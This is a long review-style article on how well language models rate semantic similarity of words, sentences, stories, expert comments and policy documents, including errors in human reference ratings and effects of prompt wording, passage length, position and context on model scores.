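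Word pairs are quicker to rate than sentences, so researchers can use larger samples. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 659 word pairs that people had rated for both similarity and relatedness. It defines both terms more narrowly than most STS researchers do. Two words are similar if they name the same kind of thing, like "dog" and "wolf", and related if they play different roles in the same situation, like "dog" and "bone". Synonyms such as "car" and "automobile" therefore score high on similarity and low on relatedness.

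The prompt defined both terms, described each part of a scale from 0 to 1, and gave worked examples. The model wrote two sentences of reasoning and then the two scores. Xiao and colleagues measured how well the model's scores agreed with the human ratings using a Pearson correlation.

| Model | Mean | Similarity | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.850 | 0.885 | 0.815 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.858 | 0.879 | 0.837 |
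| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning mode | 0.777 | 0.706 | 0.848 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 0.808 | 0.814 | 0.801 |

With 659 pairs, DeepSeek-V4's correlation of 0.879 has a confidence interval of about 0.86 to 0.90. This is not clearly different from Claude Haiku 4.5's 0.885 for similarity, but Grok's 0.706 is clearly lower. Grok had the highest correlation for relatedness, however, so its low average does not mean it rates everything poorly. DeepSeek-V4 was the only model whose ratings were not noticeably too high or too low on average, which correlation does not measure.

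DeepSeek-V4 matched human ratings more closely when it gave its reasons before its scores. The mean correlation was 0.818 when the reasons came after the scores, 0.854 with one sentence of reasoning before them, and 0.858 with two. Putting the reasons first also roughly halved the model's confusion of similarity with relatedness. Reducing the prompt to bare definitions, without the described scale and the examples, lowered the mean correlation to 0.839.

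These figures may be slightly too high, because Xiao and colleagues used the same 659 pairs to choose the prompt and to report the results. Whether a score of 0.86 is as good as a person's depends on how well people agree with one another about these pairs.

Language models matched the human ratings far better here than cosine similarities from an OpenAI embedding model, which had a Spearman correlation of only 0.347 with the similarity ratings and 0.182 with the relatedness ratings. The language models' agreement was measured with a different statistic, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. A likely reason is that a single cosine cannot separate similarity from relatedness, while a language model can be prompted for each one. On English sentences, however, the best embedding models did better than the best language models.

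Human ratings of words also depend heavily on how similarity is defined. When ratings are converted to a scale from 0 to 1, "breakfast" and "dinner" score 0.941 in the data that Xiao and colleagues used and 0.149 in SimLex-999, another well-known set of human ratings. The first group of raters scored the pair high because both are meals, while the second scored it low because one cannot replace the other. A model could agree with both groups only if the prompt specified which meaning of similarity to use.

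Other research on words has found similar results. *Prompting instruction-tuned LLMs for semantic similarity values* used the Dutch, English and Mandarin versions of SimLex-999 and found that scores correlated better with human ratings when the researchers put each word pair in a separate prompt. *Can a Large Language Model Replace Humans at Rating Lexical Semantic Relations* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic on English and Portuguese data and found that their ratings correlated strongly with human ones. One of the Portuguese data sets was recent, so the researchers could check whether models do better with ratings that may have been in their training data. "Strongly" can describe any correlation from about 0.7 upwards, so this supports the results of Xiao and colleagues but does not make them more precise.

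### Averaging several models

When Xiao and colleagues averaged the scores of DeepSeek-V4, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen-Turbo, the mean correlation with human ratings rose to 0.886, higher than any single model's. Averaging partly cancels the models' individual errors, as it does with human raters.

The size of the gain depends on how similar the models' errors are. Suppose k models have an average correlation of r with the human ratings and ρ with one another, and their scores are equally spread out. The correlation between their average and the human ratings is:

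r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

For similarity, the three models' ratings have an average correlation (r) of 0.846 with human ratings, and their combined score reached 0.892. The formula for the correlation of a combined score then implies an average correlation between models (ρ) of about 0.85, so the models agree with one another about as well as they agree with people. Adding more similar models could not raise the combined score's correlation with human ratings above r/√ρ, or about 0.92, because errors that all the models share would remain.

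Most of the possible gain therefore comes from the first two or three models. Adding Claude Haiku 4.5 as a fourth raised the mean correlation by only 0.007, to 0.893, and it was by far the most expensive of the four. Xiao and colleagues left it out and used the other three to rate 71,346 new pairs. They kept the variation between the three models' scores as a sign of uncertainty. That variation would help with the problem Wang, Wang and Nakov raised if models disagree about the same pairs as people do. How well the models' average matches the human average doesn't show whether they do.

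### Stories

The stories in SemEval's 2026 competition are a harder test. In *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026), annotators read a plot summary and chose which of two others was more similar as a story. They considered the course of events, the outcome and the theme, and ignored names and settings. In one training example, Anna loses her purse, and a stranger finds and returns it. The closer match is a story in which a stranger returns a lost engagement ring. In the other story, a man loses his backpack and finds it himself.

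Twelve experienced annotators judged summaries from Wikipedia, each four to eight sentences long. The final data contain 1,039 triples, each with one story and two candidates. Two people gave the same answer on 831 of 1,237 triples, or 67%. Annotators chose the first candidate 58% of the time, so they would agree by chance on 0.58² + 0.42², or 51%, of the triples. After correcting for chance, agreement is only 0.33 as measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Two competing teams rated some of the triples again and found almost the same agreement among their own annotators.

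Hatzel and colleagues estimate that a single annotator gives the correct answer 78% of the time, assuming that each triple has a correct answer, that all triples are equally hard and that all annotators are equally good. Under these assumptions, two annotators who agree are correct nearly 92% of the time. After including the triples that a third person had to decide, Hatzel and colleagues estimate that at most 89% of the published answers are correct.

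The best of 44 systems matched the published answers on 78% of 400 test triples. It prompted one language model several times with the same question and took a majority vote, with extra steps when the votes were divided. The next two systems scored 75.75% and 75%. Sampling error is about four points either way, so the ranking of the top three could easily have been different. A simple prompt to GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 67%. A measure of word overlap scored 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

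Hatzel and colleagues conclude that the best system is roughly level with an individual annotator, since both figures are 78%. But the annotator's 78% is an estimate of how often the annotator is correct, and the system's 78% is its agreement with published answers that contain errors. If the annotator's errors are unrelated to those in the published answers, the annotator would match them on:

0.78 × 0.89 + 0.22 × 0.11 = 0.72

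The best system would then be about six points better than an individual annotator. The true lead may be smaller, because a misleading detail could cause the same error in both the system and the published answers. Still, one of the teams that re-rated triples found that language models agreed with the published answers more often than its own annotators did.

The scores are low partly by design. Before any person saw the triples, Hatzel and colleagues gave each one to two language models and kept only those on which the models disagreed. One of these two models must be wrong on every remaining triple, so their average accuracy on the test is 50%, however good they are at judging stories. In a pilot without this step, language models did very well, and people did only slightly better. The 78% therefore applies to hard cases, and a researcher with an ordinary collection of stories should expect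 a higher figure.

### Experts' ideas

In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can tell which comments on student work express the same idea, regardless of how similar their wording is. They showed experts three sets of comments on one piece of student work and asked which set was the odd one out. Some of the comments came from teachers and some from language models. Ten mathematics educators made 640 judgments of comments on students' reasoning, and seven English teachers made 458 judgments of feedback on essays.

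The researchers put the same question to GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, five times for each triplet. They then compared the share of experts who chose each item, p, with the share of the model's answers that did, q, using the Hellinger distance:

H = √(1 − Σ√(p × q))

The sum runs over the three items. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the experts and the model never chose the same item. Unlike accuracy, it reflects how divided the experts were.

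| Method | Mathematical reasoning | Essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all three items | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| Cosine from an embedding model (ada) | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4.1, rating each pair | 0.624 | 0.452 |
| GPT-4.1, choosing the odd one out | 0.541 | 0.374 |

GPT-4.1 was closest to the experts when it chose the odd one out directly, but it was still far from them. The mathematics results should be read cautiously because most likely only one expert judged each triplet. The 0.650 in the first row equals √(1 − √(1/3)), the distance between equal shares for the three options and a unanimous choice, and it did not vary between triplets, so the recorded expert choice was unanimous every time. If only one expert judged each triplet, 0.541 is GPT-4.1's distance from individual experts, who might have disagreed with one another just as much.

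The comparison also puts embedding models and pairwise ratings at a disadvantage. Nam and colleagues had to convert similarity scores into the probability that each item is the odd one out, and their formula makes these probabilities nearly equal unless the scores are far apart. Suppose a model gives comments A and B a similarity of 0.90, and gives C a similarity of 0.80 to each of them. The formula assigns C a probability of 1 − 1.60/2.50, or 0.36. If all the experts chose C, the distance would be 0.63, barely better than if the model had given all three comments equal probabilities, even though it correctly identified C as the least similar. Embedding models often produce cosines that are close together, so the results do not show that these models are guessing.

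GPT-4.1 was useful on triplets that the experts rated as easy, but close to guessing on those they rated as hard. On easy mathematics triplets, it matched the majority expert answer 71% of the time according to the paper's main text and 73% according to the appendix. On hard ones, it matched 44% or 35% of the time, respectively, where guessing would give 33%. On hard essay triplets it matched only 25% of the time, though there were few of these and the margin of error is large.

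Nam and colleagues recommend using a language model to sort comments before experts review them, for example to find unusual sets of comments. GPT-4.1 identified 87% of the sets that experts most often picked as unusual in mathematics, and 62% in essay feedback. It also ranked pairs of annotators by the similarity of their comments. The Spearman correlation between its ranking and the experts' was 0.68 in mathematics and 0.62 in essay feedback. These results are better than those for single triplets because each one combines many judgments.

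### Policy documents

*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) uses language models to compare government documents on AI safety. The researchers listed 15 aspects, such as data quality and international cooperation. For each one, a model summarised what two documents say about it, described the differences and rated their similarity from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical).

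Three AI safety researchers rated the same aspects for two pairs of documents, which gave only 30 items. They compared the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute with a 2023 White House document and with the 2025 US action plan. The raters worked from extracted passages and model-written summaries, so anything missing from these could have affected their ratings as well.

The three researchers' published ratings show moderate agreement (interval alpha of 0.65), though Semitsu and colleagues describe it as high. Two researchers differed by 0.78 points on average, with a gap of 0.58 for the 2023 document and 0.98 for the 2025 plan.

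The five models, which included Mistral Large 3 and gpt-oss-120b, gave ratings that differed from the researchers' by an average of 1 to 2 points. Rating every aspect 2 would have produced an average difference of 1.11 points, so by this measure, most of the models' ratings were probably no more accurate than a constant answer.

The models' ratings may still contain information, because a model whose ratings are all too high by the same amount can still rank the aspects correctly. The average size of the errors does not show whether this happened. Semitsu and colleagues suggest that the models lacked guidance, because the prompt gave a short label for each point on the scale but no detailed criteria or examples. On word pairs, criteria and examples improved agreement, but only from 0.839 to 0.858.

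The choice of model also affected the average gap more than the choice of human rater did. The gap varied by 0.43 to 0.70 points between models for any one researcher, compared with about 0.3 points between researchers for any one model.

### Does agreement fall for longer or more specialised texts?

Placed side by side, the results seem to get worse as texts become longer and require more expertise.

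| Texts | What the annotator does | Human-rated items | Best result for a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Gives two scores from 0 to 1 | 659 pairs | Mean Pearson correlation of 0.86 |
| Sentences and news articles | Rates from 0 to 5 | 230 pairs | Mean Spearman correlation of 0.75 |
| Story summaries | Chooses the closer of two | 400 triples | 78% correct, where guessing gives 50% |
| Experts' comments | Chooses the odd one out of three | 640 and 458 judgments | Distance of 0.54 and 0.37, where equal shares give 0.65 and 0.49 |
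| Policy documents | Rates 15 aspects from 0 to 5 | 30 aspects | Average error of at least 1 point |

The studies are not comparable enough to establish this. They use five different measures, and a correlation of 0.75 can't be reliably converted into an accuracy or a distance. The story triples are unusually hard because of how the organisers selected them. The models also differ. The policy study used open models, one with only 27 billion parameters, while the study of experts' comments used GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. Even on a single task, results depend on details such as the rating scale.

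Comparisons within one study are more informative, because the models, raters and measure stay the same. In El Assadi and colleagues' study, the 2022 data come from a competition on news articles, while the other English data are short texts, mostly single sentences. The nine language models averaged 77 on the English news articles, 84 on STS 2012, 86 on the STS Benchmark and only 65 on SICK, which has short, simple sentences. Among the English datasets, people scored lowest on the news articles, but by only two points. The nature of the human ratings seems to have mattered at least as much as text length.

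The effects of expertise and ambiguity are hard to separate, so some of the decline in the table may come from texts on which annotators would disagree with each other. GPT-4.1 did much better on comments that experts found easy to tell apart than on those they found hard, although all the comments required knowledge of teaching. Across the 19 combinations of task and language that El Assadi and colleagues tested, models also tended to do better where people did better, with a correlation of 0.52.

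A proper test would have the same models and people rate short and long versions of the same texts, with and without specialised content, on one scale. Several people would rate each item, so that a fall in the models' agreement with people could be compared with any fall in people's agreement with each other.

All the models named here date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. Newer versions may score higher, but any errors in the published answers limit how high they can score. If 89% of the published answers about stories are correct, a model that judged every story correctly would score only 89%.

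## How much of the disagreement comes from errors in the human ratings?

A model can lose points for disagreeing with a human rating that is wrong. Researchers have studied this closely for conditional similarity, a version of the task in which annotators compare two sentences on one stated aspect. When trained annotators re-rated part of that data, they changed more than half of the ratings, though many of the changes reflected new rules rather than mistakes.

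### Similarity under a condition

*C-STS* (Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues, 2023) introduced conditional similarity because an ordinary similarity rating depends on which aspect the rater has in mind. Raters see two sentences and a condition, and score how similar the sentences are in that respect, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (the same). For example, a sentence about a windsurfer and one about a surfer score 5 for "the base of the object", because both people stand on a board. The same sentences score 1 for "the way the object is propelled", because wind moves the windsurfer and a wave moves the surfer.

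The sentences are captions of similar photographs. For each pair, crowd workers wrote one condition that makes the sentences similar and one that makes them different, and other workers then rated the 18,908 items. On a sample of 100 items with three raters each, kappa was 0.61.

Some conditions concern details that are missing from one or both sentences. One pair mentions "a large, bucking bull" and "a large brown and white bull", and the condition is the colour of the bull, which the first sentence doesn't give. Another pair is about hot dogs, and the condition is "the number of dogs". Other conditions are ambiguous. A rater who has to compare "the climber" in two sentences about people with backpacks can't tell whether to look at the clothes, the activity or the place.

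Other ratings look like plain mistakes. Under the condition "gender of person", raters gave a little girl and a woman a similarity score of 1, but gave a man and a girl a 4.

### Corrections by people

In *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity* (Tu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), annotators re-rated 150 items under the original instructions, and their ratings matched the original ones only 40% of the time. The original crowd workers seem to have agreed with one another more often, since their kappa of 0.61 means they gave the same rating at least 61% of the time. The two figures come from different samples, but random carelessness would not produce this pattern, because careless raters agree with each other even less than with a careful rater. The crowd workers may have shared habits that the new annotators did not.

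Four trained annotators then re-rated the 2,834 items of the validation set, the part of the data meant for checking models during development. They followed extra rules. If a condition had only two possible answers, such as whether two numbers match, they had to rate it 1 or 5, or 3 if the answer was uncertain. They had to read a bare noun such as "the table" as the type of table. They could also mark a condition as invalid, and removed 214 items (8%) for this reason.

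Tu and colleagues report an error rate of 55%, but they count every changed rating as an error. For example, a 4 for a pair of scenes, one with two people and one with three, becomes a 1 under their new rule even if the original rater was careful. The share of real mistakes must therefore be lower than 55%.

The correlation between the original and corrected ratings is 0.49, so a model that reproduced the corrected ratings perfectly would score only 0.49 against the original ones. GPT-4's best score against the original ratings was 0.44, which Deshpande and colleagues took as a sign that the task was hard for it. A later version of GPT-4 scored 0.64 against corrected ratings. The two sets of items were different, and the second had no invalid conditions, but much of GPT-4's apparent weakness probably came from errors in the original ratings.

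### Corrections by language models

Re-rating the whole data set by hand would have been expensive, so Zhang and colleagues used language models for the training set, which is four times as large as the validation set. GPT-4o first rewrote unclear or clumsy conditions. For example, "What the person is holding" became "object being held". GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then re-rated every pair under the new condition, and the researchers averaged these ratings with the original human rating.

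Averaging reduces the effect of a mistake but does not remove it. In one pair, both sentences describe elephants, but the original rating for the name of the animal was 2. If both models gave the pair a 5, the average would be (2 + 5 + 5)/3 = 4, which is the new rating in the paper. The prompt also had no option for an invalid condition, so the models had to give a number even when a sentence lacked the information.

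Zhang and colleagues checked the ratings in several ways:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's ratings against human-corrected ratings | Spearman correlation of 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings against human-corrected ratings | Spearman correlation of 0.66 |
| Claude's agreement with itself over five runs on 100 items | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.865 |
| Original human ratings that the researchers judged inaccurate | 69 of 300 (23%) |
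| Agreement between the original and new ratings | Cohen's kappa of 0.247 |

They also trained a small model to predict similarity from embeddings, using either the old or the new ratings. They tested it on 30% of the items that Tu and colleagues had corrected (about 790).

| Training ratings | Training conditions | Test conditions | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original | 0.6854 |
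| Original | Original | Rewritten | 0.6968 |
| Original | Rewritten | Rewritten | 0.6939 |
| New | Rewritten | Rewritten | 0.7393 |

Rewriting the training conditions did not help, so the rise from 0.6939 to 0.7393 came from the new ratings. The 5.4-point gain in the paper's abstract is the difference between the first and last rows, and about one point of it comes from rewriting the test conditions.

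### Were the original raters wrong?

The 23% figure is the most direct estimate of human error. About a third of the inaccuracies, or roughly 8% of the sample, were serious. However, the researchers who made the new ratings also did the checking, and they don't report hiding which ratings were original and which were new.

The kappa of 0.247 shows that many ratings changed, but not which version was right. Plain kappa also ignores the size of each change, and some conditions changed too, so the old and new ratings for those pairs don't measure the same thing. But the original rating makes up a third of each new rating, which should raise the agreement.

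The test ratings are better evidence because people made them earlier, without the new model ratings. Training on the new ratings brought the small model closer to the judgment of these trained human annotators, so models agreeing with themselves can't explain the gain.

The gain could still come partly from a shared convention. The models compared numbers by a rule much like the one behind the test ratings, but the original crowd workers did not have this rule. Conditions about number make up 17% of the training data, so a separate result for the other 83% would show how much of the gain remains without the shared rule.

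Another weakness is that the rewritten test conditions might hint at the answers. GPT-4o was instructed to make the conditions match the human ratings, which suggests that it had access to them, possibly including the test ratings. One rewrite turned "The setting" into "urban environment", which is narrower. Any such hints probably had little effect, because rewriting the test conditions alone raised the score by only about 0.01, and the last two rows of the table use the same test conditions.

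Averaging also accounts for some of the gain, since three ratings are usually more reliable than one. With slightly different settings, training on ratings from GPT-4o alone gave 0.709, and from Claude alone 0.720. Averaging the two gave 0.722, and adding the original human ratings raised this to 0.731. So a single model's ratings were somewhat better training data than the original human ones, but the human ratings still contained useful information. A fairer test of people against models would include an average of three human ratings.

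### Where people agree least

El Assadi and colleagues found that models outperformed people most on tasks where people agreed least. They conclude that the models were reproducing consistent labelling patterns, including mistakes, rather than understanding the texts better.

Their clearest examples come from other tasks and from embedding models. Two people who sorted short texts by emotion had a kappa of only 0.39. They matched the published labels 46% of the time, compared with 75% for the best embedding model. Some of those labels are plainly odd. One text, by a person who feels "very cheated" by a partner who spends hours gaming, is labelled "joy", so a model that gives this answer has learned something about the labels rather than about emotions.

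The pattern is less clear for similarity. On the two English data sets where the raters' correlation with each other was at least 0.75, the best embedding model outscored people by 1 and 5 points. On the two where that correlation was about 0.6, it outscored them by 11 or 12 points. But on these two low-agreement sets, language models did better than people on the STS Benchmark and worse on SICK.

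Some of this pattern would appear even if the reference ratings were perfect. When two people disagree about a pair, at least one of them differs from the reference, which lowers the human score and gives a consistent model an advantage. We can't tell from low agreement alone whether the raters, the reference or the instructions are at fault.

El Assadi and colleagues suggest improving or dropping data sets where the correlation between raters is below 0.6. The STS Benchmark, at 0.58, falls below this cut-off, although their appendix lists it as reliable. With 50 pairs, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from 0.36 to 0.74, so the sample is too small for such a cut-off.

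The Russian news data, on which most of the language models beat the human rater, have more specific faults. El Assadi and colleagues found stray page numbers and advertisements, as well as pairs in which one text reports a company's earnings and the other adds the amount and the reasons for it. Such pairs are marked as identical in the reference ratings, but human annotators rated their similarity at 2 or 3. A model that gives little weight to added details would score well on these pairs. However, the original raters may have been judging whether two articles report the same event, in which case their ratings are not mistakes. One person's ratings of 30 pairs are not enough to determine whether they were.

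### Telling the explanations apart

When a model scores higher than people on a data set, it may have learned the habits of the people who labeled the data, or it may be more consistent than raters who get tired or careless. Another possible explanation is that the texts or instructions allow more than one reasonable answer.

Some similarity ratings clearly fit the third explanation. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity*, asked 15 language-processing researchers to re-rate pairs from the STS Benchmark. For "Someone is grating a carrot" and "A woman is grating an orange food", the ratings ranged from 0.5 to 4.5 and averaged 2.4, almost the same as the published 2.5. The published rating is a good estimate of the average opinion, but many careful readers would not choose it.

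Ambiguity can also affect both people and models. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified texts from 14 political science studies themselves and had 13 language models do the same. The task was yes-or-no classification, not similarity rating. The models disagreed with one another mainly on texts that also divided the three researchers, and clearer instructions increased agreement both among the researchers and between them and the models.

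Fresh human ratings of the same pairs would help to separate these explanations. A model that has learned labelling habits should match the published ratings better than the fresh ones, while a model that is simply consistent should match the fresh average at least as well. GPT-4 scored higher against the corrected conditional ratings than against the originals, which is evidence against learned labelling habits, at least for that data set. Asking the same people to rate the pairs again a few weeks later would also help, because careless raters would often contradict themselves, while people who interpret an ambiguous pair differently from one another would mostly repeat their earlier ratings.

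A third test is to have experts judge the disputed items without knowing who gave which answer. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, did this for a related task, deciding whether one text is factually consistent with another. They took 160 items from each of four data sets and compared the original labels with the combined answer of several language models. Two of the researchers then judged every disagreement without seeing either answer.

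| Type of text | Items on which the models and the label disagreed | Items with a wrong label | Share of disagreements due to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| Fact checking | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

Paraphrases are the closest of these to similarity rating, and there the models were wrong in nearly three-quarters of the disagreements. The remaining 28% has a margin of error of about 15 points because there were only 36 disagreements. The two experts also disagreed on about a quarter of the items they judged before discussing them.

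The way experts review the labels can favour the models. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), a study of detecting invented details, the experts saw the original label and two models' reasons. If the experts could not agree, the label was decided by a majority vote that included the two models' answers. Nahum and colleagues avoided this by hiding the answers from the experts, but they re-examined only items on which the models and the label disagreed, so they could not find items on which both were wrong.

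*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares two automatic judges of model output, deals with both problems. People who could not see the labels re-judged the disputed items and a control sample of items that both judges had apparently got right. The same design would work for similarity ratings, but it would need several raters per pair, because if one expert rates a pair 3, another person's rating of 2 is not necessarily wrong.

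## What changes a model's similarity score besides the meaning of the texts?

A model's similarity score also depends on how long the texts are, where they differ, what surrounds the difference, and the prompt's wording and scoring range. Scores also vary by chance, so a model often scores the same pair differently the second time. These effects vary widely in size between models, even between versions from the same company.

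### Documents that differ in one sentence

Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues measured several of these effects in one experiment (*Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, 2026). They took passages from English Wikipedia, changed one sentence in each, and had seven models compare the changed passage with the original.

A program altered each sentence in three ways. A negation adds "not" to the main verb, as in "Caesar was not a Roman general". A name swap replaces a name or date with another of the same kind from the same article. One such swap made Cleopatra a descendant of herself. A conjunction swap changes "and" to "or" or vice versa.

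Up to nine sentences came before the altered sentence and up to nine after it, so the passages were 1 to 19 sentences long. Both passages in a pair had the same surrounding sentences, which came from the same article as the altered sentence in half of the experiment and from an unrelated article in the other half. The experiment used at least 100 pairs for every combination of model, change, context and position, and produced more than 400,000 scores.

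The prompt asked for a score from 0 to 100 based on meaning rather than wording, and described four bands:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 0 to 25 | The meaning is significantly different |
| 26 to 50 | There is some overlap, but the differences outweigh it |
| 51 to 75 | The similarities outweigh the differences, which still matter |
| 76 to 100 | The meaning is identical or nearly so |

Nobody collected human ratings of these pairs. The results therefore show how the models' scores differ, but they can't show which scores are wrong.

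### Negations, names and conjunctions

All seven models gave the lowest average scores to negations, higher ones to name swaps and the highest to conjunction swaps. Aksoy and colleagues suggest this is because a negation reverses the original claim, a name swap applies it to something else, and a conjunction swap only changes how its parts combine.

The models differed in how much a negation affected their scores. When the passage was a single sentence, the average score for the sentence and its negation ranged from 18 (GPT-4o and Gemma 4) to 52 (GPT-5.6 Sol), equivalent to 0.9 and 2.6 on the 0 to 5 scale. People could defend either score, as with the sentences about the clinic's Sunday opening. The prompt reserves its lowest band for documents that convey fundamentally different "subject matter, topics, ideas, or context", but the rater still has to decide whether an opposite claim is a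 different idea.

Low scores for negations do not prove that a model understood them. Every negation in the experiment added the word "not", so a model could have learned to lower its score whenever that word appears. Pairs such as "The bridge is closed" and "The bridge is not open" would test this, because the second sentence contains "not" but means almost the same as the first.

### Two versions from one company

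GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol are both OpenAI models, but their scores were very different:

| Result, with related context where there was any | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for one sentence and its negation | 18 | 52 |
| Gap between the averages for conjunction swaps and negations | 37 points | 5 to 6 points |
| Largest effect of moving a negation to the mirror-image position | 16.5 points | Under 3 points |
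| Passages of 15 to 19 sentences with one negation that scored 90 or more | 16% | 99% |

A cut-off chosen for one version of a model may not work for another. If a researcher removes near-duplicates by discarding one of any two documents that score 90 or more, almost every long passage with an added "not" would count as a duplicate of the original with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with about one in six with GPT-4o. The newer model's scores suit a researcher who wants to find copied text, but the older model's scores would be safer for comparing treatment instructions, where one "not" can reverse the advice.

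The three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) made similarly little distinction between the three kinds of change. But Luna's scores varied widely at every passage length, while Sol's and Terra's became more uniform as the passages got longer.

### Length and position

Longer passages got higher scores from every model, as one would expect when only one sentence differs. If each sentence counted equally and the altered one kept none of its meaning, a passage of k sentences would score:

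100 × (k − 1) / k

If altering one sentence lowered the score from 100 only by that sentence's share of the passage, the score would be 50 for two sentences, 90 for ten and about 95 for 19. With related context, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored above these values on average at every length. GPT-4o scored below them at nearly every length. Its larger drop may be reasonable, since one sentence can change the message of a whole document.

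Position had a large effect on only two models. Aksoy and colleagues found that, with related context, GPT-4o's average score was up to 5.3 points lower when the altered sentence was in the first half of the passage than when it was in the second half. The difference was up to 6.0 points for Gemma 4 and at most about one point for the other five models. The effect of position was statistically significant in 31 of 42 combinations of model, type of change and context, but with this many scores even a very small effect can be significant.

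The altered sentence always came from around the middle of an encyclopedia article, and only the amount of text on each side of it varied. The result therefore can't be explained by the fact that such articles usually open with their most important facts. GPT-4o and Gemma 4 may treat the first sentence of a passage as a statement of its topic.

The order in which the prompt names two things can also affect their similarity score. *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (2024) had models rate how similar pairs of countries are, and the ratings changed when the countries swapped places. The result may not hold for documents, which are much longer than country names, or for newer models, since the ones in the study are now old. A researcher can easily check for the effect by submitting each pair in both orders, and average the two scores if they differ.

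### Unrelated context

Scores were higher in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and type of change when the surrounding sentences came from an unrelated article. The largest increase was 9.7 points, in Gemma 4's ratings of negations.

The results from Aksoy and colleagues support the idea that related context lowers the score by contradicting the change and making it stand out. For example, the claim that O'Hare airport is not busier than Midway conflicts with an article that describes O'Hare as an airline hub, but it hardly matters in an article about the film *Goodfellas*. They also considered the possibility that related context would raise the score by making the change look like a slip in an otherwise clear passage.

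The pattern of increases also fits this explanation. For negations rated by Gemma 4, the 10th-percentile score rose by 30 points with unrelated context, while scores in the upper part of the range rose by 5 points or fewer. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern, with a rise of 15 points. This would happen if only some of the related passages contained a sentence that conflicted with the negation. The GPT-5.6 models' scores rose by 0 to 6 points across the whole range, so these results are less informative.

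A model might also raise its score when the surrounding passage is about a different subject because the altered sentence then matters less to the passage as a whole, whether or not anything contradicts it. For example, a sentence about airports is part of the main subject of an article about airports but a minor detail in an article about a film. Testing passages that are on the same subject as the altered sentence but neither support nor contradict it would distinguish between the two explanations.

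People often show the opposite tendency. Readers and listeners can miss a change in meaning when it fits the surrounding text, and some don't notice at first that an inanimate object has replaced a story's main character. But those people read or heard only one version, while the models compared two. People given both versions to compare might well behave like the models.

### The wording of the prompt

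Aksoy and colleagues also gave Gemma 4 the same passages with three other prompts. One left out the descriptions of the four bands. Another replaced them with the STS scale's six descriptions, rescaled to cover 0 to 100. The third told the model to list the facts in each document, and a program then compared the lists.

| Prompt | Average score for passages with a negation | Score for identical passages |
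|---|---|---|
| Four described bands | 81 | 100 in more than 99% of cases |
| No bands | 91 | 100 in more than 99% of cases |
| STS descriptions | 64 | 100 in more than 99% of cases |
| Lists of facts | About 50 | 58 on average |

The average scores from the first three prompts differ by up to 27 points for the same passages, partly because the prompts define similarity differently. The four bands give high scores to documents on the same subject, whereas the STS scale gives 1 out of 5 to texts that share only a topic. A negation reverses the claim but keeps the topic, so it lowers the score more under the STS descriptions.

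Under all three of these prompts, Gemma 4 still gave negations the lowest scores and gave higher scores to longer passages and to those with unrelated context, but the sizes of the effects changed. Without the bands, the gap between conjunction swaps and negations fell from 15 points to 7, and the effect of a negation's position fell from 6.0 points to 0.9. Position bias therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and a test of the same model with a different prompt may not detect it. This part of the experiment tested only Gemma 4, so the other models might respond to the prompts differently. Other prompt choices, such as asking for reasons before the score, also matter.

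The top level in the STS descriptions is for documents that are "completely equivalent", which strictly speaking excludes every altered passage. Gemma 4 nevertheless put 75% of the conjunction swaps there, most often with a score of 98. It gave identical passages 100, so the two-point gap reflects a difference that a researcher would lose by converting the scores back to the six STS levels.

### Why comparing lists of facts failed

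The prompt that asked for lists of facts was an attempt to make the score more objective. The model reads one document at a time and writes each fact as a triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Caesar; was; a Roman general). A program then compares the two sets of triples, A and B:

score = 100 × (number of triples in both A and B) / (number of different triples in A and B together)

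Pairs of identical documents averaged 58 instead of 100, and more than a third scored below 50, because Gemma 4 often wrote different triples when it read the same text again. For example, one sentence says that a half-built sloop was christened *Stork* in 1756. In the triple with the date, Gemma 4 used "the half-built sloop" as the subject in one reading and "Stork" in the other. Both are correct, but the program counts two triples as the same only if their words match, apart from small differences such as capital letters and accents. The sentence scored 33 against itself, as it would if each reading gave two triples and only one of them matched.

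Such mismatches lower the score a lot because each one removes a triple from the top of the fraction and adds one to the bottom. If two readings of a document each give 15 triples and 11 match, 73% of each list is the same, but the score is 11/19, or 58.

Longer documents gave the model more chances to vary its wording. Pairs of identical passages scored an average of 71 when the passages had up to three sentences and 53 when they had 14 or more. As a result, an altered passage scored higher than an identical pair of the same length in 37% to 41% of comparisons. The figure would be about 50% if the alterations had no effect, so the score contained very little information about the change in meaning.

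Aksoy and colleagues suggest reducing the randomness of the model's output, grouping phrases that mean the same, or accepting partial matches. Each remedy requires deciding which facts are the same, which the formula was supposed to determine. Comparing some documents with themselves before using any similarity prompt is an easy way to find such problems.

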